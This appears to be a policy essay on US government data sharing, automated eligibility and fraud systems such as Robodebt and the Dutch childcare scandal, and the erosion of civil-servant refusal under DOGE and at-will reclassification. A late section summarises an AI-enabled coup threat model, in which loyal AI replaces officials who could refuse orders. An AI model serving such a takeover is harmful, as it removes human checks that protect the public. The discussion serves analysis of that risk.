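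The majority's main reason was a 1996 immigration law, section 1373. It bars officials from restricting the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of federal, state or local law. It also requires DHS to answer state and local agencies that ask about someone's status. The majority reasoned that Congress would not have wanted officials to break either this law or the privacy laws, so section 1373 probably overrides the privacy laws where they conflict.

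Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. She read section 1373 as limiting officials who try to block an exchange, not as repealing restrictions that Congress had written into other laws. The majority called this distinction illusory because a privacy law has no effect unless someone invokes it. The majority has a respectable textual argument, but under its reading, a general 1996 clause meant to get agencies to cooperate on immigration opened Social Security's records on most of the population. The clause covers information about citizenship and immigration status, so it would not obviously justify sharing income or medical details.

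The majority thought the government would suffer irreparable harm if it could not use the tool it considered best for answering states, while Jackson thought that burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters was worse. The decision's immediate effect was small, because federal law stops most states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of an election. Five weeks before the November 2026 midterms, the administration's search for noncitizen voters had produced no purges large enough to affect the elections, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

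DHS kept using the data while Sooknanan's ruling was in force. PBS News reported that, according to the administration's court filings, officials still used Social Security data "in certain cases" to investigate possible illegal voting. In August DHS went beyond answering states' questions and began its own search for noncitizens on state voter rolls. A federal whistleblower described that search as rushed and full of errors, while DHS called it diligent and professional.

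### Tax and welfare records

The administration has also sought tax and welfare records for immigration enforcement. Tax records have stronger legal protection than most government records. Under section 6103 of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must keep them confidential unless an exception applies. One exception lets the IRS give limited information to an agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax, but that agency must supply the person's name and address and explain why it needs the information.

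In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS signed an agreement to use this exception. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, later asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the arrangement in November 2025 in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*. She found, among other problems, that the IRS had not made sure that ICE supplied each person's address with its request, as the law requires. This requirement helps limit the exception to investigations of particular people, because an agency that has to provide addresses can't easily use tax files to locate a whole population. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit viewed the agreement more favorably and declined to block it in a separate suit by immigrant groups.

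There was a similar dispute over Medicaid records. In June 2025 the health department gave DHS data on Medicaid enrollees in several states, and a group of states sued. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria in California blocked the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement. In December he allowed DHS to receive basic details such as addresses, birth dates and immigration status, but not medical records. This compromise protects the most sensitive information, but DHS can still get addresses, which matter most to people who fear arrest.

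States also sued the Department of Agriculture after it demanded records on everyone who had applied for or received food stamps since 2020, including their Social Security numbers. The department said it wanted to check the program's integrity. The states argued that federal law restricts the use of these records largely to running the program. In October 2025 another California judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily stopped the department from cutting the states' funding for refusing to hand over the records.

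People gave these agencies their details to pay tax, see a doctor or buy food. If they come to expect immigration officers to see those details, some will stop filing returns or claiming benefits their children qualify for. The government would then lose both revenue and accurate records. But it has a legitimate interest in enforcing immigration law, and Congress has authorized some data sharing for that purpose. The disputes are mostly about whether officials may use an exception meant for particular cases to transfer files routinely.

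### The government's defense of linking

The government defends SAVE by arguing that it doesn't remove anyone from a voter roll. According to its *DHS v. League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026), the system only gives states information from federal records. States decide whether to use it and what to do with the results. Noncitizens can't legally vote in federal elections, and a state enforcing that rule needs some evidence of who is a citizen. The old system was costly and cumbersome for checking voter rolls, according to The Washington Times (2025). The alternatives can also be worse. The Texas Tribune reported that an earlier Texas check flagged many naturalized citizens because it relied on outdated data.

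This is a good argument for giving states access to federal citizenship data, but a less convincing defense of how DHS did it. Nikhel Sus, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told The Washington Times (2026) that the system makes voters prove their own eligibility. This matters because a state may treat "unable to confirm" as grounds for removing a voter from the rolls. States are also not always entirely free to decline to use SAVE. Knutson reports that DHS has made some disaster and anti-terrorism funding conditional on its use.

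The benefits so far look small. If every unresolved flag in Texas was correct, SAVE found about one registered noncitizen per 8,400 voters, and not everyone who is registered votes. Federal agents in Minnesota subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution, according to *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026). The state's second-ranking federal prosecutor called the process "dysfunctional". SAVE can miss noncitizens whose records are incomplete, so these figures don't prove that almost none are registered. But they suggest that a cautious check would take little work, since Texas could have compared 2,724 names with its own license files before any voter received a letter.

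DHS has meanwhile gathered much more data with the same aim of controlling fraud. It obtained tens of millions of records in its nationwide search for voter fraud and considered using undercover agents to investigate nonprofit groups that register voters, according to internal reports described in News From The States' *Documents show DHS probed nonprofits, obtained millions of records* (2026). The reports did not specify what the records were.

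## Who decides when software settles eligibility and enforcement?

When a database check flags someone, an official can review the case before anything happens to that person. Many governments have removed this review or reduced it to a formality, so software in effect makes the decision.

The people who set up eligibility and enforcement software decide what counts as income, how high a risk score must be to trigger an investigation, which past cases a model learns from, and what happens when a person doesn't reply to a letter. Officials who dealt with the public used to settle many of these questions one case at a time, but with automation a few designers, lawyers and managers settle them for everyone at once.

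### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how this happened in large Dutch agencies that process thousands of similar cases. Their main example is student grants:

| Type of bureaucracy | Who handles a case | How student grants worked |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official who deals with the applicant and has wide discretion | Until the mid-1960s, officials judged each student's talent and need |
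| Screen-level | An official at a computer, with little discretion | By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal |
| System-level | Software, unless the person objects | From the late 1990s, students increasingly entered their own data and the computer decided |

When officials decided grants themselves, they could be very unfair in ways that software can't be, because it never sees the applicant. They gave some women smaller grants because the women could supposedly sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

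Software can't detect a good reason for an exception. Dutch police officers used to let some speeding drivers off with a warning, and prosecutors could reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras recorded speeding cars, a computer issued fixed fines, and prosecutors lost the power to reduce them for a missing sign.

Discretion remained in these agencies because laws contain vague terms that a programmer has to make exact. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into a formula, and a court later rejected their interpretation. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every case rather than only those handled by one caseworker.

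By the 2010s, computers were making most decisions in some Dutch agencies. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that they decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Other agencies then use the income figure from the tax decision to calculate benefits, so one mistake in it can cost a person several payments. Ministers and senior managers still formally approve changes to the software, and some front-line officials can influence decisions slightly by choosing what to enter. But engineers and data analysts propose the changes, and politicians often know too little about the technology to question them.

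### How much one setting can change

Dutch tax officials check the roughly 10% of returns that the software's risk rules flag. If a manager adjusted those rules to flag 11%, another 110,000 people a year would be checked. Parliament wouldn't have to vote on the change, and the people affected would probably never learn of it. A manager could also adjust the rules for a single region or occupation, and most of the extra checks would fall on people in that group.

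Training data can have a similar effect. A fraud model typically learns from cases that investigators have labelled as fraud. If they mostly investigated one group, most of the known fraud will be in that group, and the model will flag more people from it. Whoever chooses the data can therefore influence who comes under suspicion without writing a rule.

This matters for incremental capture because a group that controls the settings of such a system can change how the state treats millions of people without passing a new law or persuading thousands of caseworkers to go along.

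### The averaging error behind Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data from employers usually covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme's software spread this income evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

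Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the second half and truthfully reports no income. The software divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and gets A$1,000. It assigns her A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and treats her as having hidden it.

Suppose her benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) On an averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would be entitled to only A$150, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty to many debts, which would bring hers to A$6,435, though she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income for the period when she was working, but she claimed no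 benefits then, so this doesn't reduce the debt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It fails for people with casual or seasonal work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Australia had compared tax and welfare records for years without causing a disaster on the scale of Robodebt. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a mismatch had previously been only a reason to look more closely. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the tax figure counted as evidence of a debt unless the recipient disproved it. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week.

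The most important setting determined what happened when people didn't reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Some of the others had moved house, and some didn't understand what they were being asked to do. The department had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

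The government never changed the law to allow income averaging. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and falsely stating that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

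According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. People told the court about severe financial hardship and anxiety, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money he didn't owe.

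### Why it took four years to stop

Australia had several checks that should have stopped Robodebt. Some people appealed to a tribunal, and several members ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry in early 2017 after widespread press criticism. Officials gave the Ombudsman a misleading explanation of the earlier legal warning, and the Ombudsman's report found that the scheme followed the law. Ministers then cited the report against their critics. In August 2018 a law firm advised the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version.

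Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Their cases led government lawyers to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, who said in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and in May 2020 it promised refunds.

A first class action settled for A$112 million. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the settlements. Most of that is therefore money the government should never have claimed. The government had expected the package of measures that included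 Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this was deliberate. In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission had far more documents and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development and later became prime minister.

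These officials were protecting a policy that was supposed to save money, and there is no sign that anyone wanted to seize power. But their conduct shows how a few people can keep enforcing an unlawful rule against hundreds of thousands of others by misleading only the small number in a position to question it.

### The Dutch and Michigan cases

Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) recounts. Some parents had to repay more than €100,000. From 2013, a risk model helped choose which applications officials would check, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later studied applications from 2014 and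 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face a check or other supervisory action, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

Human officials reviewed the applications that the model flagged, but this didn't prevent the harm. They saw a risk score with no explanation, so they knew that an applicant was under suspicion but not why. Much of the damage had other causes. The tax authorities often demanded the whole year's benefit back over a small error or a missing payment, and the courts accepted this for years. A University of Antwerp summary of the case describes machine learning as only one cause, alongside several legal and political ones.

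Michigan automated its unemployment fraud decisions in October 2013. For almost two years, its computer system could issue a fraud finding without anyone reviewing the case. It sometimes spread earnings evenly over a three-month period, much as Robodebt did over a year. It also sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped using, and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

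The state's unemployment agency later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings from this period and reversed about 44,000 of them. It had wrongly accused people in 85% of the cases the computer decided alone and 44% of those in which an employee played some part. The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. But the 44% error rate shows that some human involvement can give little protection. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

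None of these three systems depended on modern AI. Robodebt used simple division, Michigan's system mostly applied fixed rules, and the Dutch risk model was much less capable than the AI that governments can buy today. Governments adopted them to save money or catch fraud, not to seize power, but they weakened or removed the step at which someone would have checked the facts.

### Automated decisions in the United States

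The main federal rule on human review is an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive some requirements. The memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover an American system like Robodebt.

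Benefit agencies use both kinds of software. For many years, the Social Security Administration has used a statistical model to find disability applications that are very likely to succeed, so examiners can review them sooner. This is fairly safe because a person still decides each case, and applicants the model misses go through the normal process.

A newer fraud check worked less well. In spring 2025 the agency began screening benefit claims made by phone. According to an internal document reported by the news site Nextgov/FCW that May, the check had found only two claims with a high probability of fraud among more than 110,000, and had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. The check may have deterred some fraud that the agency couldn't count, but it also delayed many honest people.

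Medicaid will be a larger test. A 2025 law gives most states until 1 January 2027 to start requiring many adult recipients to show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or earn an equivalent income. States are supposed to check existing data before asking for proof, which could spare many people the paperwork. But employers generally report wages to states by quarter, while the requirement is monthly, so someone has to decide how the software will divide a quarter's wages between months. For seasonal workers, the law allows income to be averaged over six months, which could help people keep their coverage. Australia used a similar averaging method, but without legal authority.

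Missing data can do more harm than averaging. Arkansas introduced a similar requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage before a court stopped it the following March. Harvard researchers found that more than 95% of the people it targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Most of the problem was that people had trouble reporting and proving their status, so a state that cuts off everyone whose status its data can't confirm could repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

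Medicare began a trial in January 2026 that uses AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, such as some knee operations and nerve stimulators. Private companies run the reviews and receive a share of the money Medicare saves, so they earn more when it pays for less treatment. Medicare can reduce their pay for poor performance, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse coverage. The clinician's role is a real safeguard, but Medicare also needs to check whether clinicians disagree with the software when they should.

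Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans already use algorithms in coverage decisions. Federal guidance says the insurers must consider each patient's circumstances and can't rely on an algorithm alone. There is no good public figure for how often these tools are wrong. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients appealed only 11.7% of the plans' refusals of advance approval in 2023, so most refusals were never reviewed. The plans reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals in full or in part, but this isn't a good estimate of the algorithms' error rate, because many of the refusals didn't involve AI and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

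DOGE also used AI to help choose which contracts to cut at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In June 2025 ProPublica published the code and the results. A DOGE engineer instructed a language model to label contracts "munchable" if the department could do without them, and it flagged more than 2,000. The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It listed roughly 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as a few thousand dollars.

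The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should simply follow the tool's output, and the department said its staff had reviewed every contract before cancelling any. ProPublica could confirm that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, so the review seems to have stopped most of the suggested cuts, at least by then. Still, the engineer's short description of what was essential determined which suppliers had to justify their work. Current models are much stronger than the AI of early 2025 and could easily read the full contracts. A better model would make fewer mistakes about a contract's value, but someone would still have to tell it which services veterans could do without.

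Immigration enforcement provides the clearest recent example of officials acting on computer results without much review. In spring 2025, a small team at ICE searched an FBI crime database for the names of about 1.3 million foreign students, a task that needed no AI, and got about 6,400 matches. Officials then terminated thousands of these students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. Some of the students had faced only minor charges that prosecutors later dropped. Court evidence showed that an official who received a list of 734 students ordered all of their records terminated within a day. The government began restoring the records in late April, after students had filed more than 100 lawsuits and judges had repeatedly ruled for them.

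ICE officers also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify that compares a person's face with government photographs. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different wrong names for the same woman in Oregon. One case is not enough to estimate how often the app is wrong. A more general concern is how much weight officers give its matches. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told the committee that officers could treat a match as definitive, even over a birth certificate. If so, ICE has given the app's match priority over the person's own evidence, much as Robodebt did with tax figures.

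### When software decides better than officials

Software can also make government fairer by applying the same rule to everyone, without the fatigue or personal dislike that can affect an official's decisions. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved substantially when they were fully supported by expert systems, which are programs that apply detailed legal rules. In the same research, most errors occurred where the system covered only part of a decision, because officials relied on it too much. Zouridis and colleagues also credit automation with making large agencies faster and more equitable.

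These benefits are greatest when the law sets a precise rule and the agency has the right facts. Dutch child benefit largely depends on a child's age and residence, which public registers record reliably, so caseworkers have little to judge. Consistency helps only if the rule is lawful and the data fit it. Robodebt was consistent, but it lacked a fact the law required, the person's actual income in each fortnight.

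Software is also easier to test than a large workforce. Before a new system affects anyone, an agency can run thousands of old cases through it and see which results change. If Australia had compared averaged income with the payslips of a few hundred recipients, it would have discovered the problem in weeks. Instead, the department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating its pilot. Language models need more testing than fixed rules, because a small change in the instructions or a new version of the model can change the answers.

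Auditors can examine software in detail if the agency keeps the rules, the data behind each decision and a record of who changed what, but agencies don't always do this. Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in the two Dutch systems they studied, because programmers had added to the old code for years. A caseworker can at least try to explain a decision, though the explanation may leave out a prejudice that influenced it.

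The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to challenge them, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Publishing every fraud threshold would help people evade detection, so it makes sense to publish the rules that determine what people are entitled to and show the fraud thresholds only to auditors.

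Human review works only if reviewers can see the underlying facts, have time to check them and can overturn the result. An agency can test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their caseload and counting how many they catch. It also needs to look for patterns in successful appeals. When several Australian tribunal members rejected income averaging, the department should have suspended every debt that depended on it, including those of people who had never appealed.

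## What check is lost when AI replaces civil servants?

Automated decisions take away an official's judgement in individual cases. If a government replaces whole groups of staff with AI, it also loses people who could refuse an improper order from above. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar put this at the center of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can run a state alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police, tax collectors and clerks.
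2. Those people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell others about it, so a ruler can't go too far beyond what enough of them will accept.
3. Advanced AI could do their work.
4. If the AI is loyal only to the leader, the leader no longer needs those people's cooperation, and the limit disappears.

A sudden AI-enabled takeover mostly involves armed force. A head of state who controlled autonomous weapons wouldn't have to persuade soldiers to surround a parliament. In a gradual takeover, an elected leader brings AI into government for ordinary reasons, puts it under the control of their own office, and uses it to watch opponents and work around officials who object. Each step leaves fewer people who could resist the next one. Elections may continue until the leader is powerful enough to ignore the results.

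The number of people involved matters because each of them might expose an unlawful plan. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI reduces the number of people to five, that chance rises to about 90%. Real officials don't act independently, because fear spreads and leaders pick helpers they trust. Many people can also work on an unlawful scheme without realizing it, as they did on Robodebt. But a leader who needs fewer people can choose them more carefully.

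### How often do officials refuse?

Nobody has a good count of how often officials have stopped abuses by refusing orders, because successful refusals often stay private and there is no record of the orders that leaders never gave because they expected staff to object. Still, some well-documented refusals clearly mattered. In 1972 President Nixon's counsel gave the head of the US tax agency a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. The agency head took it to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and he locked the list in a safe. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got in and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

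Officials who resisted DOGE's access in 2025 had less success. Two security chiefs at USAID, John Vorhees and Brian McGill, refused to give DOGE staff classified material. PBS, citing unnamed officials, reported that the law required them to refuse because the staff lacked the necessary clearances. The administration put both men on leave, and DOGE staff got in anyway, according to Associated Press' *USAID security leaders on leave* (2025). Kate Miller, an adviser to DOGE, denied that anyone had seen classified material "without proper security clearances", in a post quoted in The Journal's *USAID security leaders on leave*.

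A senior Treasury official left after resisting DOGE's request for access to the payment systems, and DOGE staff gained access within days. Michelle King, the acting head of Social Security, left in February 2025 after a dispute over access to records. The president replaced her with Leland Dudek, a more junior official whom the agency had put on leave for helping DOGE.

These cases show that one person's refusal does little to stop a leader who can quickly find a replacement, but it can still expose what is happening. In February 2025 the acting US attorney in Manhattan, Danielle Sassoon, resigned rather than drop a corruption case against the city's mayor, and several other prosecutors resigned too. The Justice Department eventually found someone to sign the request to dismiss the case. But Sassoon had alleged in a letter that the mayor was offering help with immigration enforcement in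 return for the dismissal, and the letter became public. The judge then dismissed the case permanently, so that the government could not influence the mayor by threatening to revive it.

Disclosure has also been more effective than refusal in the Social Security case. Charles Borges, the chief data officer who filed the first whistleblower complaint, could not stop the DOGE team, but he gave Congress and journalists something to investigate. The government's later admissions "seemed to confirm some key concerns" he had raised, according to Nawaz and Loffman (2026), but they did not confirm the alleged copying of the Numident database. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the whistleblower behind the 2026 complaint stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

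In *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, Guedes-Neto and Peters (2025) used survey experiments to ask 942 officials in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do if a government gave them undemocratic orders. Willingness to resist was considerable in all three countries, highest in Brazil and lowest in the United States. Officials may overstate their willingness to resist in a survey, or hide plans that could get them fired.

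Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the second problem by using list experiments with 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys. In a list experiment, people say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. One group sees an extra, sensitive item, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people it applies to. Many of the attorneys were willing to shirk if given antidemocratic orders, and fewer were willing to commit sabotage. A list experiment gives better evidence than a direct question, but it still measures intentions.

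Whether officials act on such intentions seems to depend on the people around them. A Brazilian study described in Stanford Social Innovation Review found that support from colleagues, professional associations and credible complaint channels made officials more likely to resist openly. *A Bulwark of Democracy?*, an experiment with Norwegian civil servants, found that signals from their direct managers changed how they reacted to democratic backsliding. Cutting most of an office's staff could therefore make those who remain less willing to object, because they would have fewer colleagues to back them up. A government could also influence many officials by controlling their managers.

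### What protects an official who says no?

Under the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, a US federal agency can't fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for refusing an order that would break a law, rule or regulation. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, argue that few employees know this. They say that fear for their jobs led many Social Security staff to keep giving DOGE access after a court had forbidden it, but they cite no evidence for this. In its own corrections, the agency confirmed that some access continued after the order but didn't explain why.

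The protection also depends on the agencies that hear complaints. An employee who is fired for refusing an order can normally appeal the dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board or go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. Gotbaum and O'Keefe say the administration has systematically undermined both.

On 3 June 2026, Trump moved about 8,000 senior career staff into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which makes them much easier to fire. They can no longer challenge a dismissal before the board, and their own agencies will investigate their whistleblower complaints (Global Government Forum, *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*, 2026). The 2017 law still forbids punishing them for refusing an illegal order, but they can no longer turn to the usual outside bodies to enforce it. Agencies had only a week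 to make the change (Wagner, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, 2026).

These staff make up only about 0.4% of the federal workforce, and the administration had originally expected to move 50,000. But their jobs give them unusual influence. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) analyzes the list of more than 4,800 positions, some held by several people. The list includes many managers, a significant number of lawyers and human resources staff, and some scientists. Many of the jobs concern purchasing, personnel and budgets rather than policy. People in such jobs would have to approve an irregular contract or hire, or advise that an order was unlawful. If managers' signals matter as much as the Norwegian study suggests, the change could also make their subordinates more cautious.

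Bednar thinks the administration started small to improve its chances in court and will add more positions later. An official said in June that no more transfers were expected in the immediate future. By August the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert, according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026).

Unions and other groups have sued over the new category. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman rejected a broader claim that civil service law usurps the president's constitutional powers. He said accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", Wagner reported.

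### The democratic cost of protecting officials

Officials who can refuse orders can also block policies that voters chose. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that career employees in Trump's first term refused to help with cases about racial discrimination in higher education, and with new rules on sex discrimination in schools, because they personally disagreed with the policies. It adds that firing an employee and dealing with the appeal often takes a year or more. The order creating the new category cited research in which only about two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct. Under any president, an agency serves the public badly if it can't remove a dishonest or incompetent manager.

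The White House also cited a Napolitan Institute (2025) poll in which a plurality of senior federal employees in Washington said they would ignore a lawful order from Trump that they considered bad policy. Among managers who had voted for Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, 69% said they would ignore the order and 17% said they would follow it. Among Trump voters, 78% said they would follow it.

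This is worrying, but the poll is weak evidence of what officials do. It defined managers as federal employees in the Washington area who earned at least $75,000, a group that must include many people who manage nobody. The question also concerned a hypothetical order from a president whom most of the Harris voters presumably disliked, and they might well have answered differently about an order from a Democrat.

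The academic studies raise a similar problem. A treasury attorney who quietly shirks an antidemocratic order has to decide alone what counts as antidemocratic, and another attorney could use the same methods against a lawful tax reform. Open refusal on legal grounds is easier to defend, because a court or an independent board can decide whether the official was right. The 2017 law protects only this kind of refusal, not refusal based simply on dislike of a policy.

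The case for making it easier to dismiss people who block lawful policy is therefore strong. Congress could do this without removing outside review, for instance by setting a short deadline for appeals and letting an agency keep the employee away from the disputed work in the meantime. Under Schedule Policy/Career, the White House promises that agencies will ignore political affiliation when they fire people, but the agencies will mostly judge their own compliance.

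### How many federal jobs have gone?

The federal workforce shrank quickly in 2025. Across 22 major agencies, it fell by nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3%, between the end of December 2024 and early January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). About 378,000 people left, and agencies hired 127,000. The cuts were very uneven:

| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
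|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −45.6% |
| OPM | 3,037 | 2,006 | −33.9% |
| Treasury | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% |
| Social Security | 57,952 | 49,988 | −13.7% |
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% |

The total has changed little since then. OPM's *Workforce Changes* puts the net loss between 20 January 2025 and September 2026 at 258,108, although some Defense Department data for September are missing. These official counts are somewhat lower than the Cato Institute's figure of about 300,000. In December 2026 OPM took two of its public workforce dashboards offline, describing this as a precaution while it reviewed how much of the underlying data people could access (Heckman 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*). If the dashboards stay offline, outsiders will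 find it harder to follow further changes.

Federal hiring has partly recovered in 2026, but not in some jobs that involve a lot of judgement. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) compared hiring from January to August with the same months in earlier years. The Department of Veterans Affairs had hired six claims examiners, who decide disability claims, instead of the usual 1,000 or so. The tax agency had hired one revenue agent instead of about 370. Government lawyers were quitting at nearly twice the highest rate before 2025. Losing them matters because they are often the first to notice that a plan is illegal, as they were with Robodebt.

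### Did AI take over the work?

There is little sign that AI caused these losses. GAO traces them to presidential orders, a hiring freeze and incentives to leave. About 129,000 people left under the deferred resignation program, which let them stop working but stay on the payroll for several months. Only about 6,300 were formally laid off. Because employees chose whether to take the deferred resignation offer, the program was poorly suited to cutting the jobs that software can do.

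Most of those who took the offer have not been replaced by other people either. Agencies had refilled 20,600 of the jobs, according to an analysis reported in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM disputed the findings but said they showed that about 85% of those who left had not been replaced. The figures are consistent, since 20,600 is about 15% of the 141,000 people OPM now counts as having taken the offer. But an unfilled job doesn't mean AI is doing the work. Colleagues or a contractor may be doing it, or it may not be getting done at all.

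Agencies gave AI tools to many of their remaining staff. In August 2025 the General Services Administration launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. The health department made ChatGPT available to all its employees that September, and in December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for about three million people. In June 2026 the General Services Administration published a guide to cutting, streamlining and automating work, Government Executive reported. The guide drew on the agency's own experience, which by then included losing more than a third of its staff.

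Some officials hoped that AI would make up for lost staff. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in May 2025 that better technology, helped by the AI boom, could keep tax collection strong as the IRS shrank. WIRED reported the same month that a recruiter linked to DOGE wanted to use AI agents to do work equivalent to at least 70,000 federal jobs. These were statements of intent, and the closest thing to actual replacement is probably at Social Security, which expanded an automated phone agent to answer many of the calls to its national number. But staff who answer routine calls rarely have a chance to stop an abuse of power.

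AI's limits explain less of this than they would have in early 2025. Current systems can write and test software, review long files and draft legal documents with little help, so they could probably do much of a claims examiner's desk work. But they can't inspect a slaughterhouse or arrest anyone, and they may make mistakes that an experienced official would catch. Agencies have published little evidence on how well AI systems handle whole cases.

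But a leader could bypass civil servants with AI that does only part of their job. In 2025, DOGE sometimes depended on career staff, for instance to open payment systems at the Treasury or extract email addresses at OPM. Each request gave someone a chance to ask what the data were for. An AI agent with administrator access could do both tasks, and the only people who knew might be those who gave the orders.

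Job cuts and AI are more dangerous together than separately. A government that loses a quarter of its tax staff has fewer people who might refuse to target an opponent, but also less capacity to do the targeting. AI could restore that capacity without bringing back the people who might object.
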